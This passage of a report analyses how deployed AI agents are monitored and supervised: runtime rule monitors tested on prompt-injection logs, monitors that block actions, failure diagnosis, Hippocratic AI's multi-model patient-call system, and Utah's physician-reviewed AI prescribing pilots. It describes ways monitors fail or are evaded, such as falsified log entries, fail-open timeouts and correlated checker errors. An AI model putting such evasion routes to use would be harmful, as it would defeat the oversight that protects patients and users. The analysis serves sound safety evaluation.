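In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested such rules without running any agent. They ran logs published by other researchers through a monitor called MonPoly. Their five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, disabled a protection, moved money, sent data out or changed a device or setting.

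In GPT-4o logs from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). At these rates, if one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the flagged runs would be attacks. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking actions.

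The false-alarm rate is high because each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. With no approvals in the log, the rule "no transfer without approval" has the same effect as "no transfer", and a list of risky words would have given the same verdicts. In recordings from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which users reply to the agent, 52.5% of runs contained explicit permission before the agent made a change.

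Kekatos and colleagues did better with a rule that used account history, flagging bank transfers only when the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. On GPT-4o's runs, false alarms fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. These false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs from many models.

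This rule relies on the log to identify known payees, and an attacker may try to falsify the log. Kekatos and colleagues therefore tested a stricter version that treats a payee as known only if the details were returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. Falsified entries reversed the verdict in up to 94% of the flagged banking runs under the looser rule, but in none under the stricter one. Detection and false alarms stayed the same. The result covers only the falsifications they tested, and an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat the stricter rule.

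The general rules often fired early enough to be useful. In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 18% it fired at that call. In the remaining 30%, no rule fired. These figures show when a warning would have been available, but not how an agent would have reacted to a block, because no agent was running.

None of the published attack logs contained real times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to test rules with deadlines. MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. They propose that every logged event carry 12 fields:

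- the time, actor, tool and action
- the object, recipient and source of the data
- identifiers for the approval and the session
- the state before and after the action
- how far the source can be trusted

Uber's six fields would not be enough to apply the deletion rule above, because they don't include the item the agent wants to delete or the approval to delete it.

### Scripted workflows and four live runs

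In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) ran monitors inside a working agent program, where they could stop an action. The agent responds to computer incidents. Before it applies a repair, it needs an approval given within the last six steps and a checkpoint saved within the last three. A temporal monitor enforces this rule and also blocks reports marked as secret. A second monitor checks the destination and contents of each outgoing report.

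Ferrando scripted seven sequences containing 28 safe requests and six unsafe ones. With no monitor, all six unsafe requests took effect. Each monitor alone let two through, and the two together blocked all six. No configuration refused a safe request. The temporal monitor could not recognize a bad destination or a secret report that someone had wrongly marked as safe, and the report monitor had no record of approvals.

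These results show that the monitors work together as designed, but six hand-written cases are not enough to estimate an error rate. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, chose the actions in only four further runs. Each covered one scenario and ended as intended, so these runs show little about how the monitors would handle a model's unexpected choices.

After a refusal, Ferrando's monitor keeps the failed attempt in the log and judges each new request against the relevant history. The "always" in the deletion rule, read literally, becomes permanently false at step 4, when the agent tries to delete B without approval. A monitor that blocked every request from then on would refuse even properly approved deletions. In Ferrando's tests, the agent could publish an acceptable report after the monitor had refused an unsafe one. Resetting the monitor after each refusal would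 be a poor alternative because it could erase approvals and cancellations that still matter.

Missing information can make a monitor allow forbidden actions or block legitimate ones. In another scripted test, the agent needed approval for the specific incident it was reporting. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the monitor's input, the monitor let the agent report one incident with an approval for another. When he withheld the events that contained the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. Leaving out routine events also makes an old approval look recent, because his monitor measures an approval's age in steps.

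His argument that a monitor can prevent every violation depends on four conditions. Every action must pass through the monitor, which is the coverage that Toyoda and colleagues measured. Actions must take effect one at a time, so that one action cannot change the situation after another has been checked but before it runs. The monitor must reject every violation, and a monitor that fails must block the action. If an operator allows actions whenever the monitor times out, the guarantee doesn't hold during those timeouts.

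### From a failed run back to its cause

An agent may trigger a guardrail days after the step that needs repair. For example, the shop's agent stores a wrong price on Monday and uses it for a refund on Friday. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies on recording and analysing agents' work, including 16 methods for diagnosing failures. Four of these methods identify which agent in a group caused the failure, five identify which step caused it, and seven aim to identify both.

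Some methods search the log by narrowing down which steps could have caused the error. Others use a model trained on earlier failures or compare the case with past diagnoses. One group of methods builds a graph of which steps depended on which, then works backwards from the error. In the refund example, it would trace the amount to the memory entry, and that entry to the message the agent misread. This separates the step that introduced the error from the later steps that passed it on.

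An operator can test a suspected cause by returning to a saved state, correcting the step and letting the agent continue. If correcting Monday's price leads to a correct refund on Friday, the Monday entry was probably the cause. Because the model's output varies between runs, the operator should run both the original and corrected versions several times, using simulated tools.

The contents of the log limit all these methods. Wang and colleagues find that agent logs usually include inputs, outputs and timing, but less often include the permissions behind an action, the agent's stated reasons or the links between cooperating agents. Some tools have a model reconstruct the agent's reasoning when it is missing. The reconstruction may be plausible, but it is an inference and should not count as a record of what happened.

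All 16 diagnosis methods work only after a run has ended, so they can guide a repair but cannot stop the action. They have also been inaccurate on difficult cases. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems, the best method tested at its release identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Newer methods may do better, but at that accuracy a reviewer can use the identified step only as a starting point.

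## Hippocratic AI's patient phone calls: an agent supervised by other models

Hippocratic AI, an American company, runs agents that phone patients for hospitals and health insurers, for example to check on someone who has just left hospital. A patient may be about to take another overdose, so tracing a failure after the call would be too late. In the company's system, Polaris, other models follow each call and can correct the speaking model or bring in a nurse while the patient is still on the line. The company has published impressive figures on how well this works, but almost all the evidence comes from the company itself.

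### One model speaks, others check

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design of the agent, which educates patients and follows up on their care but does not diagnose. A primary model with 70 to 100 billion parameters talks with the patient, and specialist models of similar size follow the conversation. The medication specialist compares what the patient reports taking with the prescription, or with limits that physicians have approved. Another specialist checks laboratory results and vital signs in the same way, and a third looks for symptoms that may need a human nurse. Others confirm the patient's identity, track which topics the agent has covered or look up hospital policy.

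Each specialist returns a structured result, and ordinary code turns it into a short instruction in the primary model's prompt. The primary model writes the reply, so a correct warning reaches the patient only if that model follows the instruction. Instructions can conflict, so the company trained the primary model to prioritize those about human intervention.

By 2026, Polaris had more than thirty models supervising a core model of 300 billion parameters, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026). Some checks now pause the system before it takes a sensitive action.

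### An overdose reported by phone

In an invented call, based on one of the company's examples, a woman with a sore back tells the agent that she takes 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day. Her daily total is 4,800 mg, above the 3,200 mg limit in the company's example.

The software first detects that she has finished speaking and turns the sound into text, which goes to the primary model and the specialists at the same time. Inside the medication specialist, one model picks out the word "ibuprofen", and a second compares the dose with the limit and returns "high". The primary model then receives an instruction that the dose could be harmful and that the human intervention specialist should take over. The agent tells her that this amount could harm her and asks her to hold while it connects her to a nurse.

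All this has to fit into a natural pause. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, but Mukherjee and colleagues aim to start speaking within about one second. Detecting the end of speech and transcribing it take 150 to 300 milliseconds, the primary model needs about 400 milliseconds to begin its answer, and producing the first sound takes another 100 to 200. That leaves 100 to 350 milliseconds for the phone line and for any specialist that the primary model has to wait for.

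Polaris therefore uses synchronous checks only when the reply depends on their result. With an asynchronous specialist, the primary model answers without waiting and receives the specialist's instruction for a later turn. If the dose check ran this way, the agent might first ask where the woman's back hurts and warn her one turn later. The delay would do little harm unless she hung up before the warning or the agent had just told her that the dose was fine. If she starts speaking again, perhaps to add "no, sorry, four times", the system restarts its work with the fuller text. That correction matters because it lowers the total to 3,200 mg, exactly the limit.

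The decision to transfer a call is harder when the patient mentions a symptom. One model must flag "my neck really hurts" but ignore a complaint that work is "a pain in the neck". A second model tracks whether the agent has asked all the follow-up questions in the protocol, and a third decides whether a nurse should take over. Less urgent matters go to the care team afterwards. When a simulated patient reported a blood pressure of 140 over 90, for example, the agent made a note for the team and continued.

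### What 307,000 test calls measured

The company's largest evaluation, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, appeared in 2025. The testers were 6,234 US-licensed clinicians (5,969 nurses and 265 physicians). It covers four versions of the agent and more than 307,000 calls; Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, gives the exact number as 307,038.

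The review had three tiers. The clinicians spoke with the agent as a patient would and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. Nurses at the company then assessed whether each concern was valid and how serious it was. Physicians in emergency medicine and primary care settled the complex cases. The categories were correct advice and incorrect advice that could cause no harm, minor harm, severe harm or death.

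| Version | Correct advice | Possible minor harm | Possible severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Polaris | about 80% | – | – |
| Polaris 1.0, as reported in 2025 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 1.0, as reported in 2026 | 93.23% | 1.83% | 0.32% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The two accounts agree on the later versions but not on version 1.0. Possible severe harm became more common between versions 1.0 and 2.0 according to the 2025 figures, but fell by two-thirds according to the 2026 figures. The 2026 paper also reports 6,527 clinicians and 306,965 calls, with 99.58% correct advice in the final version. It does not explain these differences. The overall improvement is large enough to hold despite them, but the data do not support the precision implied by the decimal places.

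All the rates depend on what the first clinician noticed, because the later tiers reviewed only flagged concerns. These clinicians had to act as patients and judge the advice at the same time, so they could easily have missed some errors. If they noticed only half, the true rate of correct advice for Polaris 3.0 would be 98.76%. A second review of randomly chosen unflagged calls would show how many errors they missed.

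Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the zero in the last row to mean that the risk of severe harm was completely eliminated. Their confidence interval for the final version, 99.53% to 99.63%, implies a sample of about 64,000 calls. Even if none of those calls contained a severe error, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors would be about one in 21,000 calls (three divided by 64,000). At that rate, 10 million calls would contain about 470 severe errors.

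Their comparison with human clinicians, who gave fully correct advice in 81.16% of cases, is also weak. The same figure appears in Mukherjee and colleagues' 2024 paper, where it comes from a much smaller exercise in which 60 nurses posed as patients, spoke to other nurses and filled in a survey about the calls.

### Calls with real patients

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 made 1.85 million patient calls, which Hippocratic AI counts separately from the test calls. By 2026, patient calls had passed 10 million. In *Built For Trust*, its marketing for Polaris 5.0, the company claims more than 725,000 test calls and 200 million live "interactions". An interaction appears to be smaller than a call, since the 2026 paper reports 115 million interactions.

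For Polaris 4, Mukherjee and colleagues report 99.9% correct advice "across all connected calls". This seems to be a result from live calls, although the paper lists it in the same table as the test results for earlier versions. The apparent improvement from 99.38% could so be partly due to the change from tests to live calls. Many live calls are routine, such as those delivering normal mammogram results, and a patient is less likely than a nurse to recognize wrong advice.

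The escalation rate is just as hard to interpret. The share of calls that needed a human, either immediately or within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The company credits better specialists, which it says avoid needless transfers, and reports an escalation error rate of 0.07%. The paper classes all of these errors as harmless but doesn't separate missed escalations from needless ones. Because few patients need a human, even this low error rate could mean that the system missed a substantial share of those who did. That share could be anywhere from zero, if all the errors were needless transfers, to about one in 12 (0.07% out of 0.84%), if all the errors were missed escalations and every escalation made was necessary.

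The evidence on paperwork is better because the checks can find errors that nobody flagged. Human experts rechecked every field of the forms the agent filled in during a random 2.5% of live calls, and corrected at least one field in 0.44% to 0.58% of those calls. For clinical errors, the paper mentions retrospective audits of live calls but gives no sample size. LLM judges, which DoorDash also uses on its support chats, score every call for qualities such as empathy and compliance with policy.

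People from the company also co-wrote the studies of live use that Mukherjee and colleagues cite. The largest comes from WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, where the agent held nearly 2 million conversations in 13 months. Average patient ratings ranged from 8.65 to above 9 out of 10. Only 460 of the 1,627 patients in the colonoscopy programme gave a rating, and a satisfied patient may still have received wrong advice.

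### When two checkers make the same mistake

A second checker helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose patients make 10,000 dangerous statements, and the primary model and the medication specialist each miss 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the errors are correlated, the formula has a second term:

share missed by both = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

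Here *a* and *b* are the two checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same statements.

| Correlation (invented) | Missed by both, of 10,000 | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 0.2 | 280 | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 550 | 5.5 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 times |

A shared input alone can make the checkers' misses highly correlated. Suppose speech recognition garbles 500 of the dangerous statements, for instance by turning "eight hundred" into "one hundred", so that no model receives any sign of danger. Each checker misses these 500 and another 500 at random. About 526 statements then get past both checkers. A third checker of the same kind would reduce this to about 501, but adding more could never bring it below 500.

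Polaris has several possible causes of this kind. All its models work from the same transcript and may rely on the same patient record, so an outdated prescription in that record could mislead them all. The company trained the primary model and the specialists together, largely on conversations acted out by nurses and patient actors, so a situation that nobody acted out could be unfamiliar to every model. The specialists also receive the earlier conversation, including any false statement by the primary model. The model that evaluates doses depends on another model to recognize the medicine's name first.

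### The developers' answer

Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2024 that redundancy keeps the system safe when the primary model misses something. A specialist has a narrower task and less irrelevant text to process, and it can use a physician's dose table instead of facts remembered from training. In 2026 the company published error rates with and without the supporting models:

| Type of error | Primary model alone | Whole system |
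|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a human | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Recognition of medical speech | 7.3% | 7.3% |

If both columns cover the same conversations, the supporting models let through only about 0.3% of the primary model's medication errors (0.01 ÷ 3.1). This ratio already includes any correlation between the models' misses, so it is more useful than multiplying their separate miss rates. But the paper does not give the denominators. If the 3.1% refers to conversations about medicines, the 0.01% refers to all calls, and one call in 20 concerns medicines, the comparable error rate for the whole system would be 0.2%, and the supporting models would have let through about 6% of the errors. Both estimates also assume that the auditors recognized errors that every model had missed. The company could measure the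 correlation directly by having testers report known overdoses and recording which models missed each one.

The last row of the table shows no improvement because extra checkers cannot restore words that the system misheard. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that better reasoning alone could make a system "more fluent at rationalizing incorrect inputs", so they also improved the input. A new speech recognizer, which uses earlier turns and the patient's details, cut the word error rate on medical speech from 15.7% to 7.8%. Another model rechecks one-word answers, in which "no" can be misheard as "now", and cut errors in them from 2.4% to 0.2%. When the system is uncertain, the agent asks about the specific name or dose.

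However, using the patient's details could create a new shared error. A recognizer biased toward the medicines in the record might transcribe a new medicine as one with a similar name that is already there, and the medication specialist would then find a match in the record.

A check that consults a separate source avoids part of this problem. For appointments, Polaris compares what the agent has told the patient with the hospital's scheduling system. In an audit of thousands of interactions, this live check reduced false confirmations from 0.49% to 0.13%. The company reports that a later check caught the remaining ones within minutes, which gave staff time to call the patient back.

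### ADVOCATE and a separate supervisor

The US government is funding a supervising agent as a separate project. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) announced its ADVOCATE programme for patients who have heart failure or have had a heart attack on 13 January 2026, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). ARPA-H wants an agent that can schedule appointments, support diagnoses, recommend when a human should step in, and write and change prescriptions, for which Utah relies on staged physician review. These powers go well beyond those of Polaris. The goal is authorization by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

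ARPA-H's documents list the supervisor as a required product of the programme. The announcement of the contract awards includes it alongside the patient-facing agent and a deployment plan. The supervisor is meant to ensure that all clinical agents in use give safe and effective recommendations. Contractors must build one, but the announcements do not forbid running a clinical agent without it.

They also don't specify when the supervisor has to act. The ARPA-H programme page describes an "overseer" that monitors agents after deployment. Such monitoring could mean stopping a wrong prescription or finding it the next day. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI*, a consultancy's summary, describes real-time monitoring and control of agents for any disease.

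Building the supervisor separately could reduce correlated errors, but only if it differs from the agent in its model, training and sources of information. If both were built on the same commercial model and used the same patient record, they could still approve the same wrong dose.

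## AI prescribing in Utah: physician review that shrinks as evidence builds

Since January 2026, Doctronic, a telehealth company, has run an AI agent that renews prescriptions in Utah. Physicians supervise the agent, and the state plans to have them check fewer of its decisions as evidence of its safety builds up. The agent's escalations and the physicians' verdicts on its decisions go to the state office that decides how much autonomy it gets.

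Utah normally allows only licensed clinicians to prescribe. Under a 2024 law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product for a limited time. Doctronic's terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

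### What the agent may do

The agent can renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine or change a treatment. It can renew only the roughly 190 drugs on a fixed list, called a formulary. Many of these treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes injections and controlled substances.

An outside service first confirms the patient's identity. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. Next, the agent queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It also asks the patient about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

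In a hypothetical case, a man's bottle of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, is labeled 10 mg, but Surescripts lists a later prescription for 20 mg. The agent is not allowed to choose between the two doses, so a physician takes over. The agent must also escalate when a case is too complex or the patient's answers suggest a complication from the medicine.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists receive each renewal marked as AI-generated and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. Both kinds of referral should be counted separately from the agent's own escalations. An escalation by the agent may only reflect caution, but a pharmacist's referral concerns a renewal the agent had approved, so it may point to a mistake. When an identity check fails, which is also a trigger event, the agent refuses the request and gives the patient a technical support address without notifying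 a physician.

Doctronic sends the office a monthly report that gives the numbers of accepted and denied requests, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report also covers complaints and includes a random selection of redacted cases. Doctronic must tell the office about any patient harm it learns of. Under the company's plan, an LLM judge reviews every conversation, but the agreement does not require Doctronic to report how often the judge finds a fault.

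### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase in the agreement | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from these terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, followed by autonomous renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, which would be roughly a tenth of the cases the agreement requires.

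In phase two, the physician's check happens after the prescription is issued, so a patient could collect an unsuitable medicine before anyone reads the case. The danger is usually smaller than with a new prescription because the patient has taken the drug before, but it can be serious if the patient's kidney function has worsened or another doctor has stopped the drug.

The agreement lists what is measured in each phase but sets no pass marks. Phase one covers the share of requests the agent approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds escalations by patients and pharmacists, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. Having no pass marks lets the office weigh one dangerous mistake more heavily than ten trivial ones. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent has met the standard or the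 office has lowered it.

There was little direct evidence before launch. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders helped write the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. All the cases came from phase one, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed them. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the request. At least one of the two physicians considered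 the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the agent recommended it.

The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

These percentages are enough to estimate the agent's sensitivity, which here means the share of cases needing a physician that the agent escalated. Estimating it requires assuming that the first reviewer was correct and that all the escalations were clinical.

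| Per 1,000 requests | Physician needed | Physician not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Agent recommended renewal | 65 | 655 | 720 |
| Total | 258 | 742 | 1,000 |

The agent escalated 193 of the 258 cases that needed a physician, a sensitivity of about 75%, and missed the other 65. The second physician also declined to support 22 of those 65 renewals. If only those 22 count as misses, the sensitivity rises to about 90%.

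The 91% figure covers only the renewals the agent recommended. Across all requests, the agent and the first physician agreed in 848 of 1,000 cases (85%). An agent that recommended every renewal would have agreed with the physician in 74% of cases, because most requests are suitable.

Some escalations may have been administrative. If a quarter were, the sensitivity estimates would fall to 69% and 87%. The small sample adds uncertainty. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports the number of requests, but phase one covers 250 patients, some of whom asked for several renewals. If there were 200 requests, the 75% estimate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 85%.

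The seriousness of the disagreements matters as much as their number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page with a status report from about three months after launch, rates the cases reported by then between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic supplied the risk analyses. A physician had to authorize every renewal, so this record cannot show what would have happened without physician review.

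### Who decides that the agent was wrong

The second opinion raised the agent's score without any change in the agent's behaviour. It could only raise the score, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals to which the first had objected. A renewal that the first physician approved counted as correct, even if a second might have objected.

We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the second physician would object as often as the first. Per 1,000 requests, the first physician objected to 65 renewals, and the second supported 22 of those objections. A second physician who read all 720 recommendations would also object to about 65 renewals, made up of those 22 and about 43 that the first physician had approved.

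| A renewal counts as a mistake if | Mistakes per 1,000 requests | Agreement on renewals | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| both physicians object | 22 | 97% | 90% |
| the first physician objects | 65 | 91% | 75% |
| either physician objects (estimated) | 108 | 85% | 64% |

The best rule depends on the medicine. For an allergy tablet, one physician's approval may be enough. For a blood thinner, a single objection may be a good reason to stop, so the strictest rule would suit it better. The rule should be chosen before the results are known, since otherwise whoever reports them can pick the rule that gives the most favourable figure.

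The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. This is consistent with the estimate above that two physicians would agree on about 88% of the recommended renewals, compared with 91% agreement between the first physician and the agent. Comparing the agent with physicians avoids holding it to a standard that they don't meet. But most disagreements between physicians may be harmless, such as whether to wait for a routine blood test, so an agent could match their rate of agreement and still occasionally make a dangerous mistake that neither physician would make.

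A fairer procedure would have two physicians independently read a random sample of all cases, including approved ones, without knowing what the agent had recommended. A third physician would settle disagreements. The state could also plant a few unsuitable requests to measure how carefully the physicians review cases, much as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission prompts.

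### Gaps in the patient's history

Doctronic's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on what the agent had gathered. If the agent never learned that a patient had developed kidney disease, the physician might not learn of it either. Even a careful physician could then approve an unsafe renewal, and the case would count as agreement with the agent. Two physicians with the same incomplete history could make the same mistake, as could Polaris's models with a shared transcript.

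In a policy memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain the patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but a medical record may also contain test results, a pregnancy, a new diagnosis or a note that a doctor has stopped the drug. For example, a patient who takes a common type of antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which is relevant to whether the drug is still suitable.

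The office compared three options: require patients to provide the record or attend a free video appointment, encourage them to do either and note the reason if they decline, or change nothing. It recommended the second. A requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. According to the memo, pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills without the record, and many clinics approve renewals with little individual review.

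These comparisons support the office's view that ordinary practice is far from ideal, but they are weaker evidence that the agent is safe. The office acknowledges in its memo that a patient's recent history matters most in chronic treatment. It also argues that the formulary leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo it proposes requiring laboratory tests for three blood-thinning drugs and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, all of which were on the formulary.

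The memo adds rules based on several concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised about particular drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would be removed from the formulary. Before renewing a blood thinner, the agent would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and it would refer the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90.

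Such rules will probably increase escalations, so comparisons of the months before and after the change should count the affected drugs separately.

### The Medical Licensing Board's demand

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme to be suspended immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because it is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the medicine still works. Without that review, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

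The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two agencies overseeing the pilot wrote that it already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the agent had to assess each patient, and that the office could cancel the pilot. They invited the board to study the concordance and escalation figures with them.

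This reply reasonably answers the demand for immediate suspension, since physicians could still stop an unsuitable renewal. It is a weaker answer to the board's objection to automatic renewals, which begin in phase two. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, raises the same concern that continuous human review will become occasional. Whether occasional review is acceptable depends on how well the remaining checks find rare mistakes.

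In March, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had also criticized the program in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). There were no plans then for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings, and the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for errors. The state published the first results in May, and in a memo that month it proposed deleting the clause that disclaimed liability for malpractice. The office also began an independent review of the reported data. Until that review produces results, the agreement figures depend on the judgement of physicians who work for Doctronic.

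An outside team also red-teamed the system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The office's status report mentions potential vulnerabilities under hostile use but concludes that the guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely. It adds that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances without authorization. A hard stop is a rule that ends the automatic process whatever the patient says. If ordinary software checks every renewal against the formulary, a patient who persuades the model to approve an opioid still cannot get one. A patient who lies to get a permitted drug, perhaps by hiding a bleeding disorder, is harder to stop, and agreement rates from honest patients don't measure that risk.

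Seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one and that the office had set up a joint working group with the board. The agreement ran for 12 months from late October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. HealthDay (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list, while the state's undated slides mention the removal of one.

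### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Utah's next pilot goes further by letting software issue first-time prescriptions. Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering them on 5 October 2026 to adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients scan their faces from five angles and enter their medical history. The app then scores the acne and picks one of eight topical medicines. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a typical mistake should do less harm than one with a heart drug.

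According to HealthDay, a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. The app then prescribes on its own for 400 more patients, and a physician reviews those cases weekly afterwards. In the last stage, a physician checks at least 10% each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports 500 patients and daily review for the second stage, and weekly samples for the third. The 500 may include the first 100.

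Nolla must meet two conditions before each reduction in oversight, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight. The app's prescriptions must agree with the reviewing physician's decisions at least 95% of the time, and the app must not miss a single hard stop, which in this pilot means a patient who does not qualify for the drug and needs immediate escalation. The office must still approve the reduction after both conditions are met.

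Holland & Knight also describe two physicians reviewing every early prescription. If so, the pilot needs a rule for when they disagree. Doctronic's agent would fail a 95% threshold on the first physician's verdicts (91%) but pass it after the second opinion (97%).

The Medical Licensing Board had a larger role in this pilot. Nolla met with the board before the launch, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

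### How much 100 patients can prove

Suppose the app misses no hard stops in the first 100 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate of missed hard stops could still be as high as about 3% of patients. At that rate, the chance of seeing no misses in 100 patients would be about 5%. If the next 400 patients also have no misses, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, or 60 misses per 10,000 patients.

The limit is much weaker for the patients the rule is meant to protect. If only five of the first 100 patients had a condition that called for a hard stop, catching all five would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 45%, because an app that misses 45% of such patients would still catch five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Before any real patients depend on the app, the company could learn more by testing it on several hundred simulated patients who should not receive the drug.

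The 95% agreement condition has a similar problem. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from roughly 89% to 98%. The table shows the chance that an app with a given true agreement rate would pass this condition, assuming one prescription per patient.

| True agreement | Chance of passing with 100 patients | Chance of passing with 400 patients |
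|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 93% | 29% | 7% |
| 95% | 62% | 56% |
| 96% | 79% | 87% |
| 97% | 92% | 99% |

An app with 93% agreement falls short of the standard but has a 29% chance of passing the first gate. Nolla reports agreement above 96% in real cases, and an app at exactly 96% would fail the gate about one time in five. The second gate separates good apps from poor ones much better because it uses four times as many patients. However, the first gate is more important because once an app passes it, physicians no longer review prescriptions before they go out.

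Requiring 99 agreements out of 100 would exclude more poor apps but also reject many good ones. A larger first group would let through fewer poor apps and reject fewer good ones, but it would take more of physicians' time and delay the benefits. For acne creams, 100 patients may be a sensible compromise. For a drug that can cause a fatal bleed, even the 250 patients in Doctronic's first phase are few, because 250 patients without a serious mistake would still leave an upper limit of 1.2% on the rate of serious mistakes.

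The agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Five patients who receive a slightly stronger cream than the physician would have chosen count the same as five who receive a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Only the separate rule on hard stops distinguishes them, and it covers only dangers listed in advance.

### Finding two faulty prescriptions among 1,000

In the last phase of either pilot, physicians read only a sample. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, two of them faulty, and a physician checks a random 100. The chance that both faulty prescriptions fall outside the sample is:

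(900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) = 81%

The physician therefore has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of them. With a 5% sample, the minimum for Doctronic, the chance is about 10%. To reach 95%, the physician would have to read about 776 of the 1,000 prescriptions, which is not much less work than reading them all.

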